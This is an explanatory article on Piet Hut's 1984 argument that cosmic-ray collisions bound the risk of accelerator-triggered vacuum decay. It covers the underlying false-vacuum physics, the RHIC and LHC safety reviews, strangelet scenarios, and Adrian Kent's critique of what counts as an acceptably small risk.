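# Piet Hut's 1984 bound on collider-triggered vacuum decay

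## What vacuum decay is and why colliders raised the question

In 1984 the astrophysicist Piet Hut published "Is It Safe to Disturb the Vacuum?", a conference paper on whether an accelerator that smashes heavy atomic nuclei together could make empty space collapse into a different state. He concluded that there was no reason to worry, because cosmic rays, the fast particles and nuclei that travel through space, had already caused a great many such collisions without making space collapse.

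Physicists call the collapse vacuum decay. Hut's 1984 paper extended an argument that he and the cosmologist Martin Rees had published in *Nature* in 1983 about accelerators for single particles such as protons. Safety reviews later drew on this reasoning for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which started up in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, which started up in 2008.

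### The metastable vacuum

In quantum field theory, the framework behind modern particle physics, fields fill all of space and particles are ripples in them. A vacuum is a state without ripples, in which each field rests at some value that has a certain energy per unit of volume. A graph of this energy against the field's value may have one valley or several. If it has two valleys of different depths, separated by a hill, a field resting in the shallower one returns there after a small nudge, as a ball in a mountain hollow rolls back even when there is lower ground beyond the hill. This state is called a metastable vacuum, or false vacuum. The deeper valley is the true vacuum, and vacuum decay is the passage from the false vacuum to the true one.

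Something like vacuum decay has happened before. In *Vacuum Stability*, a short web page about his two papers, Hut notes that the vacuum had a higher energy very early in the first second after the big bang, and that later transitions turned the surplus into thermal radiation. Another such transition would release an enormous amount of energy and change the properties of the particles that make up all known matter, so chemistry as we know it would no longer exist.

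### How a bubble forms

Decay does not happen everywhere at once. It begins with a small bubble of true vacuum, and the fate of the bubble depends on a contest between its volume and its surface. Every bit of volume that drops into the deeper valley releases energy. The wall costs energy, because inside the wall the field has to sit on the hill between the valleys. Write ε for the difference in energy density between the two vacua, σ for the energy per unit area of the wall, and R for the radius. If the wall is thin compared with the bubble, the energy needed to make the bubble is

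E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4π/3)R³ε.

The cost grows with the square of the radius and the gain with its cube, so small bubbles lose and large ones win. Okun (2002), in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, gives the radius at which the two terms balance:

(4π/3)R³ε = 4πR²σ, so R = 3σ/ε.

A bubble of this size has zero total energy. The energy E(R) peaks at a smaller radius, R = 2σ/ε, where it equals 16πσ³/(3ε²). A bubble at rest below that radius shrinks and vanishes because shrinking lowers its energy, while a larger one expands without limit because growing lowers its energy.

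The field can get past the peak in two ways. In spontaneous decay, it passes through the hill by quantum tunnelling, with no energy supplied, and a bubble appears at the balancing radius of 3σ/ε and starts to expand. This can be so rare that a metastable vacuum lasts many times the present age of the universe. In triggered decay, a violent event, possibly a particle collision, puts enough energy into a small enough region, in the right form, to carry the field over the hill.

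The vacuum has lasted for nearly 14 billion years, so spontaneous decay is at least not fast. That survival is much less reassuring about triggered decay if nothing in that time could have triggered it. Assessing the risk of triggered decay therefore requires knowing which possible triggers have already occurred in the universe.

The wall of a growing bubble soon moves at nearly the speed of light, leaving almost no time for a warning. As Sengupta, Stojkovic and Dai (2025) explain in *The Signals of Doomsday I*, no signal from a wall moving at light speed can arrive before the wall does. They add that friction with surrounding matter and plasma might slow the wall slightly. Over a million light years, a loss of only 1 km/s would let light from the wall arrive about three years before the wall itself, though this warning would be of scientific interest only.

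Because the wall moves so fast, our survival is also evidence that distant collisions have not triggered vacuum decay. Our past light cone is the set of all places and times from which something moving at light speed or slower could have reached us by now. If a bubble had begun to grow well inside that region, its wall would already have reached us. The evidence therefore covers billions of years of collisions in distant galaxies and the space between them, as well as collisions in the Earth's atmosphere.

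### From Moscow to *Nature*

The theory of vacuum decay is about a decade older than the papers by Hut and Rees. According to Okun, T. D. Lee and G. C. Wick proposed an energy curve with two valleys of unequal depth in 1974. That same year, Okun, Igor Kobzarev and Mikhail Voloshin worked out what would happen to a universe in the higher valley. Curtis Callan and Sidney Coleman took up the problem in the United States in 1977 and coined the term "false vacuum".

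The worry about colliders arose at once, though only in conversation. Okun recalls a shiver down his back when he first thought that a collider might catalyse a bubble. He calmed himself by reasoning that every possible collision had already taken place in the early universe. A few months later he told the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, whose first reaction was that "such theoretical work should be forbidden". Sakharov then rejected the reassurance: "Nobody had collided two nuclei of lead." His objection was good because heavy nuclei like lead come from stars, which had not yet formed when the early universe was hot enough for very violent collisions. In his 1984 paper, Hut answered the same objection by looking for heavy nuclei among the cosmic rays.

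A two-page article in *Nature*, Turner and Wilczek's *Is our vacuum metastable?* (1982), drew attention to the question. Turner and Wilczek argued against the natural assumption that our vacuum must be the lowest one. A metastable vacuum can last far longer than the current age of the universe, and the way the universe cooled determined which minimum the fields settled in, which need not have been the lowest. They added that the energy densities available in laboratories and astrophysical settings fall far short of the barriers between minima. Experiments therefore cannot directly detect whether a lower vacuum exists, with magnetic monopoles (hypothetical particles carrying a single magnetic pole) as a possible exception.

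This comparison offered some reassurance about the laboratories of 1982, since a machine that cannot probe the barrier can hardly push anything over it. But accelerators were growing. Hut and Rees wanted an answer that would hold for later machines and would not depend on an estimate of the barrier, so they looked at collisions that had already happened in nature.

### Comparing a cosmic ray with a collider

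A fair comparison of collisions uses their centre-of-mass energy, which is the energy available for producing something new. When a fast particle hits one at rest, most of its energy is unavailable because conservation of momentum requires the debris to keep moving forward. When two equal particles meet head-on, their momenta cancel and all of their energy is available. This is why physicists build colliders instead of firing ever faster beams at fixed targets.

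A proton of 10²⁰ electronvolts (eV) is close to the top of the cosmic-ray range. If it strikes a nucleon (a proton or neutron) at rest in the upper atmosphere, the centre-of-mass energy is roughly the square root of 2 × 10²⁰ eV × 0.94 × 10⁹ eV, where 0.94 × 10⁹ eV is the nucleon's mass expressed as energy. The result is about 430 TeV (1 TeV is 10¹² eV), so more than 99.999 per cent of the proton's energy does not contribute to the centre-of-mass energy. If two such protons collide head-on in space, all their energy contributes, for a total of 2 × 10²⁰ eV, or 2 × 10⁸ TeV.

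The LHC's third run operates at 13.6 TeV (Ball, ter Hoeve and Stegeman, 2026, *A Determination of the Top Mass from a Global PDF Analysis*). The atmospheric collision therefore exceeds the LHC's energy by a factor of about 30, and the head-on meeting of two cosmic rays exceeds it by a factor of about 15 million. Atmospheric collisions are common enough for detectors on the ground to record their debris. Head-on meetings at the highest energies are extremely rare and nobody has seen one, so their number has to be calculated. Hut and Rees based their case on that calculation.

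Heavy ions (heavy atoms stripped of their electrons) complicate this ranking. Okun gives about 40 TeV for two gold nuclei at RHIC and, from the plans of 2002, about 1,200 TeV for two lead nuclei at the LHC. The second figure is well above the 430 TeV of the atmospheric proton. The energy is shared among more than 400 nucleons, so no single pair collides with unusually high energy, but a large amount of energy is concentrated in a region the size of a nucleus. In 1984 it was unclear whether that could help a bubble form. A comparison between protons cannot rule it out, so Hut treated heavy ions separately.

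### Is our vacuum metastable?

In 1984, many theories allowed a second valley. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 provided a specific candidate, the Higgs field, which gives other elementary particles their masses. At large field values, its energy is roughly a number λ, the quartic coupling, times the fourth power of the field. If λ turns negative, the energy curve bends down towards a deeper valley instead of continuing to rise as it does when λ is positive.

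The value of λ changes with the energy scale, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, pulls it downward. According to the review in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026), if the Standard Model (the established theory of particles and forces) holds at all higher energies, λ crosses zero near 10¹⁰ GeV (10⁷ TeV) and our vacuum is metastable.

Without a trigger, the vacuum would be expected to last far longer than the current age of the universe. Theorists write the decay rate per unit of volume as A·e^(−S), where S = 8π²/(3|λ|). Since |λ| is small, S is large and the exponential is tiny. Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024), in *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, put the rate at about 10⁻⁸⁷¹ decays per billion years per cubic gigaparsec, a cube about 3.3 billion light years on a side. The observable universe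 over its whole age contains fewer than a million of these units of volume and time. They also found a counting mistake in earlier calculations, and correcting it raised the estimated rate by a factor of a million, from about 10⁻⁸⁷⁷.

The exponent is very sensitive to measured inputs. In the same calculation, changing the Higgs mass by one standard deviation shifts the exponent by about 35, while the same change shifts it by roughly 175 to 250 for the top-quark mass and roughly 210 to 330 for the strength of the strong nuclear force. The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *A measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the diphoton decay channel*, reports a Higgs mass of 125.06 ± 0.14 GeV after combining its data sets. This is precise enough that better Higgs measurements no longer help much, and the main unknowns are the top-quark mass and the strength of the strong force.

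Measurements of the top quark's mass do not settle whether the vacuum is stable. Baer and Barger report that full stability requires the quark's "pole mass", one of several technical definitions of its mass, to be below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. An average of measurements based on production rates is 172.1 ± 0.6 GeV, and one CMS analysis found 170.5 ± 0.8 GeV, on the stable side, though effects that CMS left out would raise it by about 1 GeV. Both are within about one standard deviation of the boundary. The most precise recent value, 172.81 ± 0.26 GeV from Ball and colleagues, is about 2.6 standard deviations above it. *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2024) found a similar range, from less than two standard deviations to about three, depending on the kind of mass measurement used. These are all below the five standard deviations that particle physicists normally require before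 they consider a result established.

The extrapolation also assumes that no undiscovered particle affects the result across many orders of magnitude in energy, and this is its weakest assumption. In *Constraining the real singlet extension of the SM*, Bosse, Hiller and colleagues (2026) added a single new particle that interacts with the Higgs field. A moderate interaction moved the edge of the stable region close to the measured values, and a stronger one made the vacuum stable by a margin of five standard deviations. So the data lean towards metastability, provided that the Standard Model holds far beyond the energies tested so far.

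### What specialists think

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) report what they believe to be the first structured survey of physicists on the question. They identified 105 researchers with suitable expertise and received 20 replies, 85 per cent of them from people who had published on vacuum decay. On average, respondents put the probability that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6 per cent.

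That mean reflects few respondents' actual views. Seven gave 70 to 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Another seven gave 10 per cent or less, many because they distrust the Standard Model at such energies. The remaining six answered 50 per cent, and often explained that they meant "unknowable".

The 20 respondents also estimated the probability that, if the vacuum is metastable, "arbitrarily advanced technology" could reliably induce decay. The reported mean was 18.8 per cent, and 11 respondents answered zero. Five gave 90 per cent or more, reasoning that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do whatever physical law permits; suggested tools included artificial black holes and accelerators the size of the Sun. The published numbers are not quite consistent, because five such answers among twenty would put the mean at 22.5 per cent or higher. Four of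 those who answered zero reasoned, much as Hut and Rees had, that if decay could be induced, it would have happened already.

Because the survey drew so few replies, it is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared the press would read the results as a warning about current experiments. Stone and colleagues suspect the same fear may have lowered some of the answers they received. They say the findings have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned facilities.

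## How Hut's bound is calculated and what it assumes

In their 1983 article, Hut and Rees estimated that some 10⁵ cosmic-ray collisions with centre-of-mass energies of 10¹¹ GeV (10⁸ TeV) or more have taken place in our past light cone, and none of them triggered vacuum decay. Because accelerators reach far lower energies, Hut and Rees called the chance of an accelerator triggering it completely negligible.

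### Reconstructing the 1983 count

Four quantities are enough to reconstruct the number. Suppose that each cubic metre of space contains n cosmic rays above a certain energy. Each moves at almost the speed of light, c, and presents a target of area σ to the others. (This area is the collision's cross-section and has nothing to do with the bubble-wall energy that also goes by σ.) Collisions then happen at a rate of roughly n²σc per cubic metre per second. Multiplying by V, the volume of the past light cone in space and time together, gives the total:

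N ≈ n²σc × V.

The value of n comes from measurements by ground-based detectors. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, uses a formula for the measured flux which implies that only one or two particles above 10¹¹ GeV hit each square kilometre per century. That corresponds to a density of about 10⁻²³ per cubic metre, or one particle in a cube 46,000 km on a side. V is 10 billion years times the cube of 10 billion light years, or about 3 × 10⁹⁵ m³s.

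The result depends mostly on σ. For any collision between two protons at very high energy, σ is about 10⁻²⁹ m², which gives an N of about 10²⁹. Most such collisions spread their energy among many particles, so no single point receives much of it. For a collision that concentrates its full energy E at a point, σ is only about (ħc/E)², the square of the quantum wavelength for that energy (ħ is the reduced Planck constant). At 10¹¹ GeV this is 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴ m², which gives an N of about 4 × 10⁴, within a factor of three of the published 10⁵.

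Hut and Rees almost certainly counted only point-like collisions, which was also the cautious choice. Strumia uses the same cross-section and credits it to the earlier work that put the most energetic collision at about 10¹¹ GeV. Strumia also gives a more exact expression for V that is about eight times smaller, so the close agreement is partly luck. But the two candidate cross-sections give answers 24 orders of magnitude apart, so there is little doubt about which one fits.

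On their own, 10⁵ harmless collisions would be weak evidence that a machine reaching 10¹¹ GeV was safe, because such a machine might produce billions of them. Real machines work at far lower energies, where many more natural collisions have occurred. At the top of the range, n² falls roughly as the fourth power of the energy and σ as the square, so N rises about a millionfold for every tenfold drop in energy.

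### Why protons were not enough

Heavy nuclei may not need a separate calculation. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) argue that energy matters only when it is concentrated in a very small volume. They point out that a batter hitting a fastball releases more energy than any collision at RHIC. They consider the energy at which individual quarks and gluons collide a better measure, and by that measure older colliders had already exceeded RHIC.

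However, even an extremely violent collision could put its energy into a region smaller than the critical radius for a bubble. *Dark energy, the colored anti-de Sitter vacuum, and LHC phenomenology*, a theoretical paper on a different possible vacuum decay, describes the requirement as "a coherent superposition of a large number of high energy quanta" spread over a comparatively large volume. A gold nucleus has 197 nucleons, and therefore nearly 600 quarks, and is several times wider than a proton. A collision between two gold nuclei therefore involves many quanta and a relatively large volume, though not the required coherence. This is why Sakharov's objection about lead nuclei was a strong one.

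Hut took up the problem in September 1983, in an invited talk at Quark Matter '83, a conference on nuclear collisions held at Brookhaven. The talk, which became the 1984 paper, extended the count to cosmic rays that are themselves heavy nuclei, including, according to Okun, collisions of uranium with uranium. Hut found no reason to worry, and said that learning what the highest-energy cosmic rays are made of would be interesting because it would sharpen the limits.

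### The numbers for RHIC

The figures that people usually quote for heavy ions come from the RHIC review, not from Hut's talk. In the revised version of 2000, Busza and colleagues update the earlier estimate to

N ~ 10⁴⁷ × (Γ_A/Γ_Fe)² × (56/A)^2.7 × (100 GeV/E)^3.4.

Here A is the number of nucleons in the nucleus, Γ_A/Γ_Fe is the abundance of that nucleus in cosmic rays relative to iron (for which A is 56), and E is the energy per nucleon in the centre-of-mass frame. The last factor is 1 at RHIC's design energy of 100 GeV per nucleon.

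The abundance is squared because both colliding particles must be of the rare kind. The number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls in proportion to that energy raised to the power 1.7, and the collision needs two of them, so the exponent doubles to 3.4. The exponent 2.7 seems to come from the same 3.4, applied to nuclei of equal total energy, minus two-thirds because larger nuclei are larger targets.

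RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years at full luminosity. If N natural collisions have done no harm, the chance of harm per collision is unlikely to be much above 1/N, so the limit on the chance of harm from RHIC's whole programme is about 2 × 10¹¹ divided by N.

| Nuclei and assumptions | Natural collisions, N | Limit for RHIC's whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Iron | 10⁴⁷ | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
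| Gold, abundance 10⁻⁵, mass factor left out | 10³⁷ | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Gold, abundance 10⁻⁵, mass factor included | 3 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Heavy nuclei, abundance 10⁻¹⁰, mass factor left out | 10²⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The review omits the mass factor from its limits for iron and gold. Including the factor, as the formula requires, weakens the gold limit about thirtyfold. The omission may be harmless, because the measured abundances are for nuclei at equal energy per nucleon, where the factor should not apply. The last row uses the lowest abundance that Okun considers for heavy nuclei.

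These limits apply to the whole run, though the review's wording can suggest that they apply to a single collision. For one iron collision the limit would be 10⁻⁴⁷. A statistician would also triple the limits, to allow for the possibility that the vacuum has survived by chance. If each collision has a probability p of triggering decay, the chance of surviving N collisions is about e^(−pN), which is still 5 per cent when p = 3/N. All of these figures are upper bounds on the risk, and the true probability may well be zero.

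Concluding from the number of past cosmic-ray collisions that colliders are safe requires four assumptions. First, a bubble that started in our past light cone would have reached us. Second, the flux and composition of cosmic rays are close to the extrapolated values. Third, the natural collisions match those in the laboratory in whatever respects matter for creating a bubble. Fourth, our survival is valid evidence of safety, even though no one would have been alive to observe the alternative.

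### Would a bubble have reached us?

The assumption that the bubble wall expands at nearly the speed of light raises little concern. Drag from surrounding matter would reduce the usable part of the light cone by only a few parts in a million. Gravity would not stop the wall either. Strumia notes that a black hole can form inside the bubble, but the wall still expands at the speed of light. Strumia also considers ways to hold a bubble back, such as surrounding it with particles hot enough to balance the pressure of the vacuum inside. For the Higgs field, this would require temperatures far higher than any in today's universe, and they would need continual adjustment.

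### How good is the count?

The coefficient of 10⁴⁷ depends on how much of space cosmic rays fill. If the iron flux in Busza and colleagues filled the whole light cone evenly, it would produce at least 10⁵³ collisions, a million times the published figure. The published figure makes sense if it includes only cosmic rays inside galaxies, which take up a tiny part of space. That is the safer assumption for iron at 100 GeV per nucleon, since magnetic fields hold such particles in their galaxies for a long time. Protons at 10¹¹ GeV are much harder to hold, so it was reasonable to assume in the 1983 count that they spread through intergalactic space.

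Assuming an even spread is still pessimistic, because the collision rate depends on the square of the density. The same number of particles collide more often if they are bunched together, as they must be near their sources. Nobody knows what those sources are. Strumia estimates that bunching multiplies the number of collisions by about 10⁶ if the particles gain their energy in galaxy-sized regions around giant black holes, and by as much as 10⁵⁹ if they gain it in brief bursts next to newly formed magnetars (neutron stars with extreme magnetic fields). Particles near a source may also have higher energies than those that reach the Earth, because protons travelling long distances lose energy to the faint radiation left over from the big bang.

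The bound's assumption about the composition of cosmic rays is less well supported. For the RHIC review, Busza and colleagues had data on iron up to about 2 TeV per nucleon, well above the 100 GeV they needed. For nuclei much heavier than iron, they knew of no direct measurements above 10 GeV per nucleon, and most of the data came from near 1.5 GeV. They extrapolated to higher energies because every species measured there becomes rarer with energy in nearly the same way, and because the mix of elements in cosmic rays matches that of the solar system to within a factor of ten.

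The extrapolation could be badly wrong without mattering in practice. For the number of natural collisions to fall to RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions, gold at 100 GeV per nucleon would have to be about a trillion times rarer, relative to iron, than it is at low energies. No known process reduces the proportion of gold to iron by that much.

Composition matters more for the 1983 figure. According to Strumia, observatories have found that the composition of the highest-energy cosmic rays is somewhere between protons and heavier nuclei, but they have not settled the mixture. An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 nucleons. If all the most energetic cosmic rays were iron, the top energy for a pair of nucleons would drop from 10¹¹ GeV to about 2 × 10⁹ GeV. This would weaken the claim about 10¹¹ GeV, which is a reason to want the measurements Hut asked for. It would hardly matter for present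 colliders, because 2 × 10⁹ GeV is still more than 100,000 times the energy of the LHC's proton collisions.

### Are the natural collisions equivalent?

In one respect, cosmic-ray collisions match collider collisions better for vacuum decay than for most other hazards, because empty space looks the same to observers moving at any constant speed. A bubble grows just as well from a collision whose debris is moving at nearly the speed of light, so cosmic rays that strike matter at rest count too. An iron nucleus needs about 20 TeV per nucleon to reproduce RHIC's conditions against a stationary target. The impact rates in Busza and colleagues imply that some 10²⁴ iron nuclei at or above that energy have hit the Moon in its lifetime. They mostly struck nuclei lighter than iron, so this count does not replace the one for gold-on-gold collisions, but it does not depend on how cosmic rays are distributed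 through the universe.

Inferring the safety of weaker collisions from that of more energetic ones assumes that extra energy does not make a collision less likely to trigger vacuum decay. Calculations by Enqvist and McDonald in *Can Cosmic Ray Catalysed Vacuum Decay Dominate Over Tunnelling?* support this assumption. They find that triggering is most likely when the collision energy equals that of the critical bubble. At higher energies, the collision sheds the excess as ordinary particles and the probability stays about the same.

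The comparison with cosmic rays fails for collisions among many separate particles at once. Strumia finds that three cosmic rays may have met at a single point at the highest energies if the sources are compact enough, but that a thousand never have. Some of the physicists who answered Stone and colleagues' survey therefore went too far in thinking that nature had probably carried out every experiment that technology could devise in 13.7 billion years. The forum post *Destroying the universe* (2026) concludes that the record places no limit on devices built to bring many particles together at such energies. Hut's extension added nuclei to the record. A nucleus can deliver hundreds of particles at once, but with much less energy per particle than the protons in the 1983 count.

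Strumia describes a simulation of such a device in which converging streams of about 20 million electrons, each with about 5 × 10¹⁰ GeV, built up a Higgs field strong enough to start a bubble. An LHC proton carries less than 10⁴ GeV. The simulation used favourable assumptions, and Strumia calls the idea unrealistic, but the cosmic-ray argument does not cover it.

### Can a collision make a bubble at all?

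In 1989 the physicist Peter Arnold argued that the harmlessness of cosmic rays does not prove the vacuum is stable. Theorists had begun to draw that conclusion, which is more ambitious than Hut's and would rule out some combinations of particle masses. Arnold's reason was that a collision may have ample energy to form a bubble and still almost never produce one, so a metastable vacuum could survive a great many cosmic-ray collisions.

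The objection is sound, but showing that collider experiments are safe doesn't require showing that our vacuum is stable. The natural collisions may have failed to trigger decay because there is no lower-energy vacuum to decay into, or because collisions are extremely ineffective at producing bubbles of it. Either way, an equivalent collision in a laboratory will not trigger decay.

Later calculations support Arnold's conclusion. For the Higgs field, Strumia finds that creating a bubble able to grow takes at least about 500 joules, roughly 30 times the energy of the collisions in the 1983 count. The larger obstacle is that the bubble consists of at least 1,000 or so Higgs particles acting together as one smooth wave, and giving each particle more energy does not reduce the number needed. Two colliding particles would have to turn into that wave in a single quantum step, with a probability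 of the order of e^(−1000), about as small as the factor that governs spontaneous decay. Even with the most generous allowance for bunching, Strumia puts the number of cosmic-ray collisions at the relevant energy below e^160, so the expected number of bubbles is effectively zero.

How much a collision raises the chance of vacuum decay depends on the thickness of the bubble's wall. When the wall is very thin, a collision of the right energy cuts the exponent to 16 per cent of its value for spontaneous decay. For thick walls, Enqvist and McDonald cite a numerical result of about 80 per cent. They calculate that cosmic rays would be a bigger threat than spontaneous decay only if the exponent fell to about a third, which requires a wall thinner than about 30 per cent of the bubble's radius. Realistic models with a noticeable decay rate have thicker walls than that. Accelerators make so many fewer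 collisions than cosmic rays do that Enqvist and McDonald consider it very unlikely that one would trigger decay.

Raising the collision energy does not seem to make decay likely either. *High-energy limit of collision-induced false vacuum decay* (2015) considers arbitrarily high energies in a simplified model with one dimension of space, and the probability stays exponentially small. In three dimensions, Strumia has to use simplified shapes for the Higgs field, so the exact exponent is uncertain. The exponent would have to be wrong by a factor of more than six for cosmic rays to become a plausible trigger.

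These calculations show safety only for the potentials they describe. Detering, Enguita and colleagues (2025), in *Higgs Criticality and the Metastability Bound*, point out that new physics at energies of a TeV or below might destabilise the vacuum, far below the 10¹⁰ GeV at which the Standard Model's instability sets in. Existing colliders could reach a barrier that low, and Strumia's numbers would no longer apply. For an unknown field of this kind, the count of past cosmic-ray collisions is better evidence of safety, because cosmic rays have always collided at those energies, whatever the shape of the barrier.

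## How the RHIC and LHC safety reviews used the bound

In 1999, as Brookhaven prepared to switch on RHIC, the safety of heavy-ion collisions became a public issue. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta 2008) begins with a March article in *Scientific American* about RHIC's plan to recreate matter not seen since the big bang. A reader, Walter Wagner, wrote to ask whether the collider was certain to stay below the energy needed to make a small black hole. Frank Wilczek, who had written with Turner in 1982 about whether our vacuum is metastable, replied that black holes were not a credible worry. He added that RHIC might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei.

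Wilczek also thought a strangelet disaster implausible, but he compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) suspected that this comparison had caused the alarm. In July *The Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the dangers: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. They found no reason to delay RHIC. The American judge Richard Posner later objected that the four had a stake in the outcome, and the physicist Francesco Calogero suggested that Brookhaven should have hired a second team to try to prove the experiments dangerous. Kapusta replies that physicists enjoy attacking one another's calculations, though he grants that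 a lawyer would naturally want two opposing sides.

The cosmic-ray argument is older than Hut and Rees's article. In January 1978 a committee at Berkeley that included T. D. Lee considered whether an accelerator called the Bevalac could create a superdense kind of nuclear matter that would swallow its surroundings. In a one-page report that few physicists ever saw, the committee cited the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays at similar energies.

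### The short treatment of vacuum decay

Busza and colleagues ruled out black holes with a short estimate. Even if all the energy of a RHIC collision ended up in the smallest region they could justify, gravity there would be only about 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form one.

The RHIC review was mostly about strangelets and had only a few paragraphs on vacuum decay. Theory strongly suggested that RHIC's energy densities were far too low to trigger vacuum decay, but the reviewers found it hard to extract a "compelling, unequivocal bound" from theory alone. They therefore relied on the count of past collisions. They checked Hut and Rees's estimates against newer cosmic-ray data, restated Hut's formula for heavy nuclei, and referred readers to his 1984 paper for the rest. The resulting limits, 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for iron and 2 × 10⁻²⁶ for gold, are the ones worked out above.

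### Why the argument is weaker for strangelets

A strangelet would be dangerous only if it were long-lived and negatively charged, because a positive one would repel nuclei. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, becoming larger and briefly positive. It would then capture electrons, become negative again, and pull in another nucleus. This cycle could continue until the strangelet had consumed the Earth.

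Busza and colleagues considered every step unlikely. They expected small strangelets to be unstable, and any stable ones to be positively charged. They also doubted that a collision could make one, since strangelets are cold and fragile and the collisions are extremely hot. For a strangelet as heavy as 20 protons, one model of particle production predicted one per 10⁴³ collisions and another predicted one per 2 × 10²⁷. Those figures are for an older, lower-energy accelerator at Brookhaven, and both models imply a lower yield at RHIC, which would make only 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

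These estimates concern a form of matter that nobody has observed, so evidence from nature would be useful. The cosmic-ray argument has a gap here, because when a cosmic ray hits a nucleus on the Moon, its momentum carries the debris forward. At an energy equivalent to RHIC's, a strangelet created at the centre of the collision would move through the lunar soil at more than 99.99 per cent of the speed of light and break up long before it stopped. The review's formula gives a strangelet with 20 units of mass and one unit of negative charge a survival chance of around 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. RHIC's beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so the same strangelet would emerge almost at rest and could lodge intact in the surrounding metal. This gap does not affect the argument about vacuum decay, because a vacuum bubble would grow equally well whatever the speed of the debris.

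The Moon is still useful evidence if some strangelets form among the fragments of the struck nucleus, which barely move relative to the lunar surface. Busza and colleagues thought this more realistic than production only at the centre. On that assumption, the Moon's survival limits the chance of a catastrophe over RHIC's ten years to 2 × 10⁻¹¹, provided that iron nuclei at lower energies make strangelets at least as readily as gold nuclei at RHIC. The limit weakens to 2 × 10⁻⁶ if strangelets form only from nuclei as heavy as gold, and to 10⁻⁵ if they form only at RHIC's energy. If both conditions are necessary, the Moon's survival sets no limit.

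Dar and colleagues considered interstellar space, where two cosmic rays occasionally collide nearly head-on and would leave any strangelet they produced moving slowly. The strangelet would come to rest in the gas between the stars, and a new star would sweep it up as it formed. If p is the chance that one RHIC-type collision produces a slow strangelet, a typical star would contain about 10¹⁶ p of them. Each contaminated star would turn into strange matter and release more energy than a supernova. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if a new type of explosion had added 50 per cent to that rate. This requires p to be below 10⁻¹⁹, so the chance of producing a slow strangelet in all of RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions is below 2 × 10⁻⁸. If stars converted very slowly, the change would be harder to notice and the limit would be 100 times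 weaker.

This argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted a ten-millionth of a second could stop in the material around RHIC and begin to grow, but in space it would decay millions of years before any star formed. The Moon argument still covers such a strangelet, because on the Moon it would meet matter at once. For both arguments to fail, a strangelet would have to be short-lived and form only at the centre of the collision. Busza and colleagues called production only at the centre "bizarre" and the short-lived strangelet "highly contrived", but conceded in their revised version that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

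### The rewording of the review

The original version was more confident. In it, Busza and colleagues wrote that the limit from supernovae lay a factor of 10⁸ below "the value required for the safety of RHIC", meaning the value at which RHIC would make, on average, one dangerous strangelet in ten years. They also said that some of their weaker limits from the Moon left "a comfortable margin of error".

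Adrian Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that one of these comfortable limits allowed up to a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying the Earth. He finds the same mistake in Dar and colleagues' claim that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Over that period, their upper limit on the probability of disaster reaches 1, so it rules nothing out.

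After hearing Kent's criticisms, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases. They declined to say what level of risk was acceptable and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent accepts this as an adequate scientific response. He is less happy about the politics because, as he understands it, the US government had authorised RHIC on the basis of the original text, and Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that text in October 2002.

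### How small is small enough?

Kent mainly objects that a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ seems negligible only if one ignores what is at stake. With a world population of 6 billion, that probability allows an expected 120 deaths.

| Evidence | Upper limit over RHIC's ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strangelets: Moon, iron at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Strangelets: supernova rate | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
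| Strangelets: Moon, gold at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Strangelets: Moon, iron at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Vacuum decay: gold | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Vacuum decay: iron | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ |

(One passage in Kent's critique gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the weakest limit from the Moon, which would double the 60,000.)

Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the question, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He would be right if anyone took the resulting 120 deaths for a forecast. Kent stresses that the true risk may be exactly zero, and Kapusta similarly notes that somebody eventually wins a lottery, but RHIC could run forever without harm if dangerous strangelets cannot exist. But Kent asks whether the bound is reassuring by itself, without the theoretical arguments. The answer depends on whether the experiment would be acceptable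 if the risk were as high as the bound. It seems safe to say that no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

Kent derives a stricter standard from British policy on nuclear waste, which limits the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people to 10⁻⁶ a year. Killing everyone alive is roughly a billion times worse, so a consistent policy would require the risk of global catastrophe to be well under 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then includes people not yet born. A population of 10 billion, living 100 years each for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, comes to 10¹⁷ lives, which lowers the threshold by another factor of 10⁷, to 10⁻²² a year.

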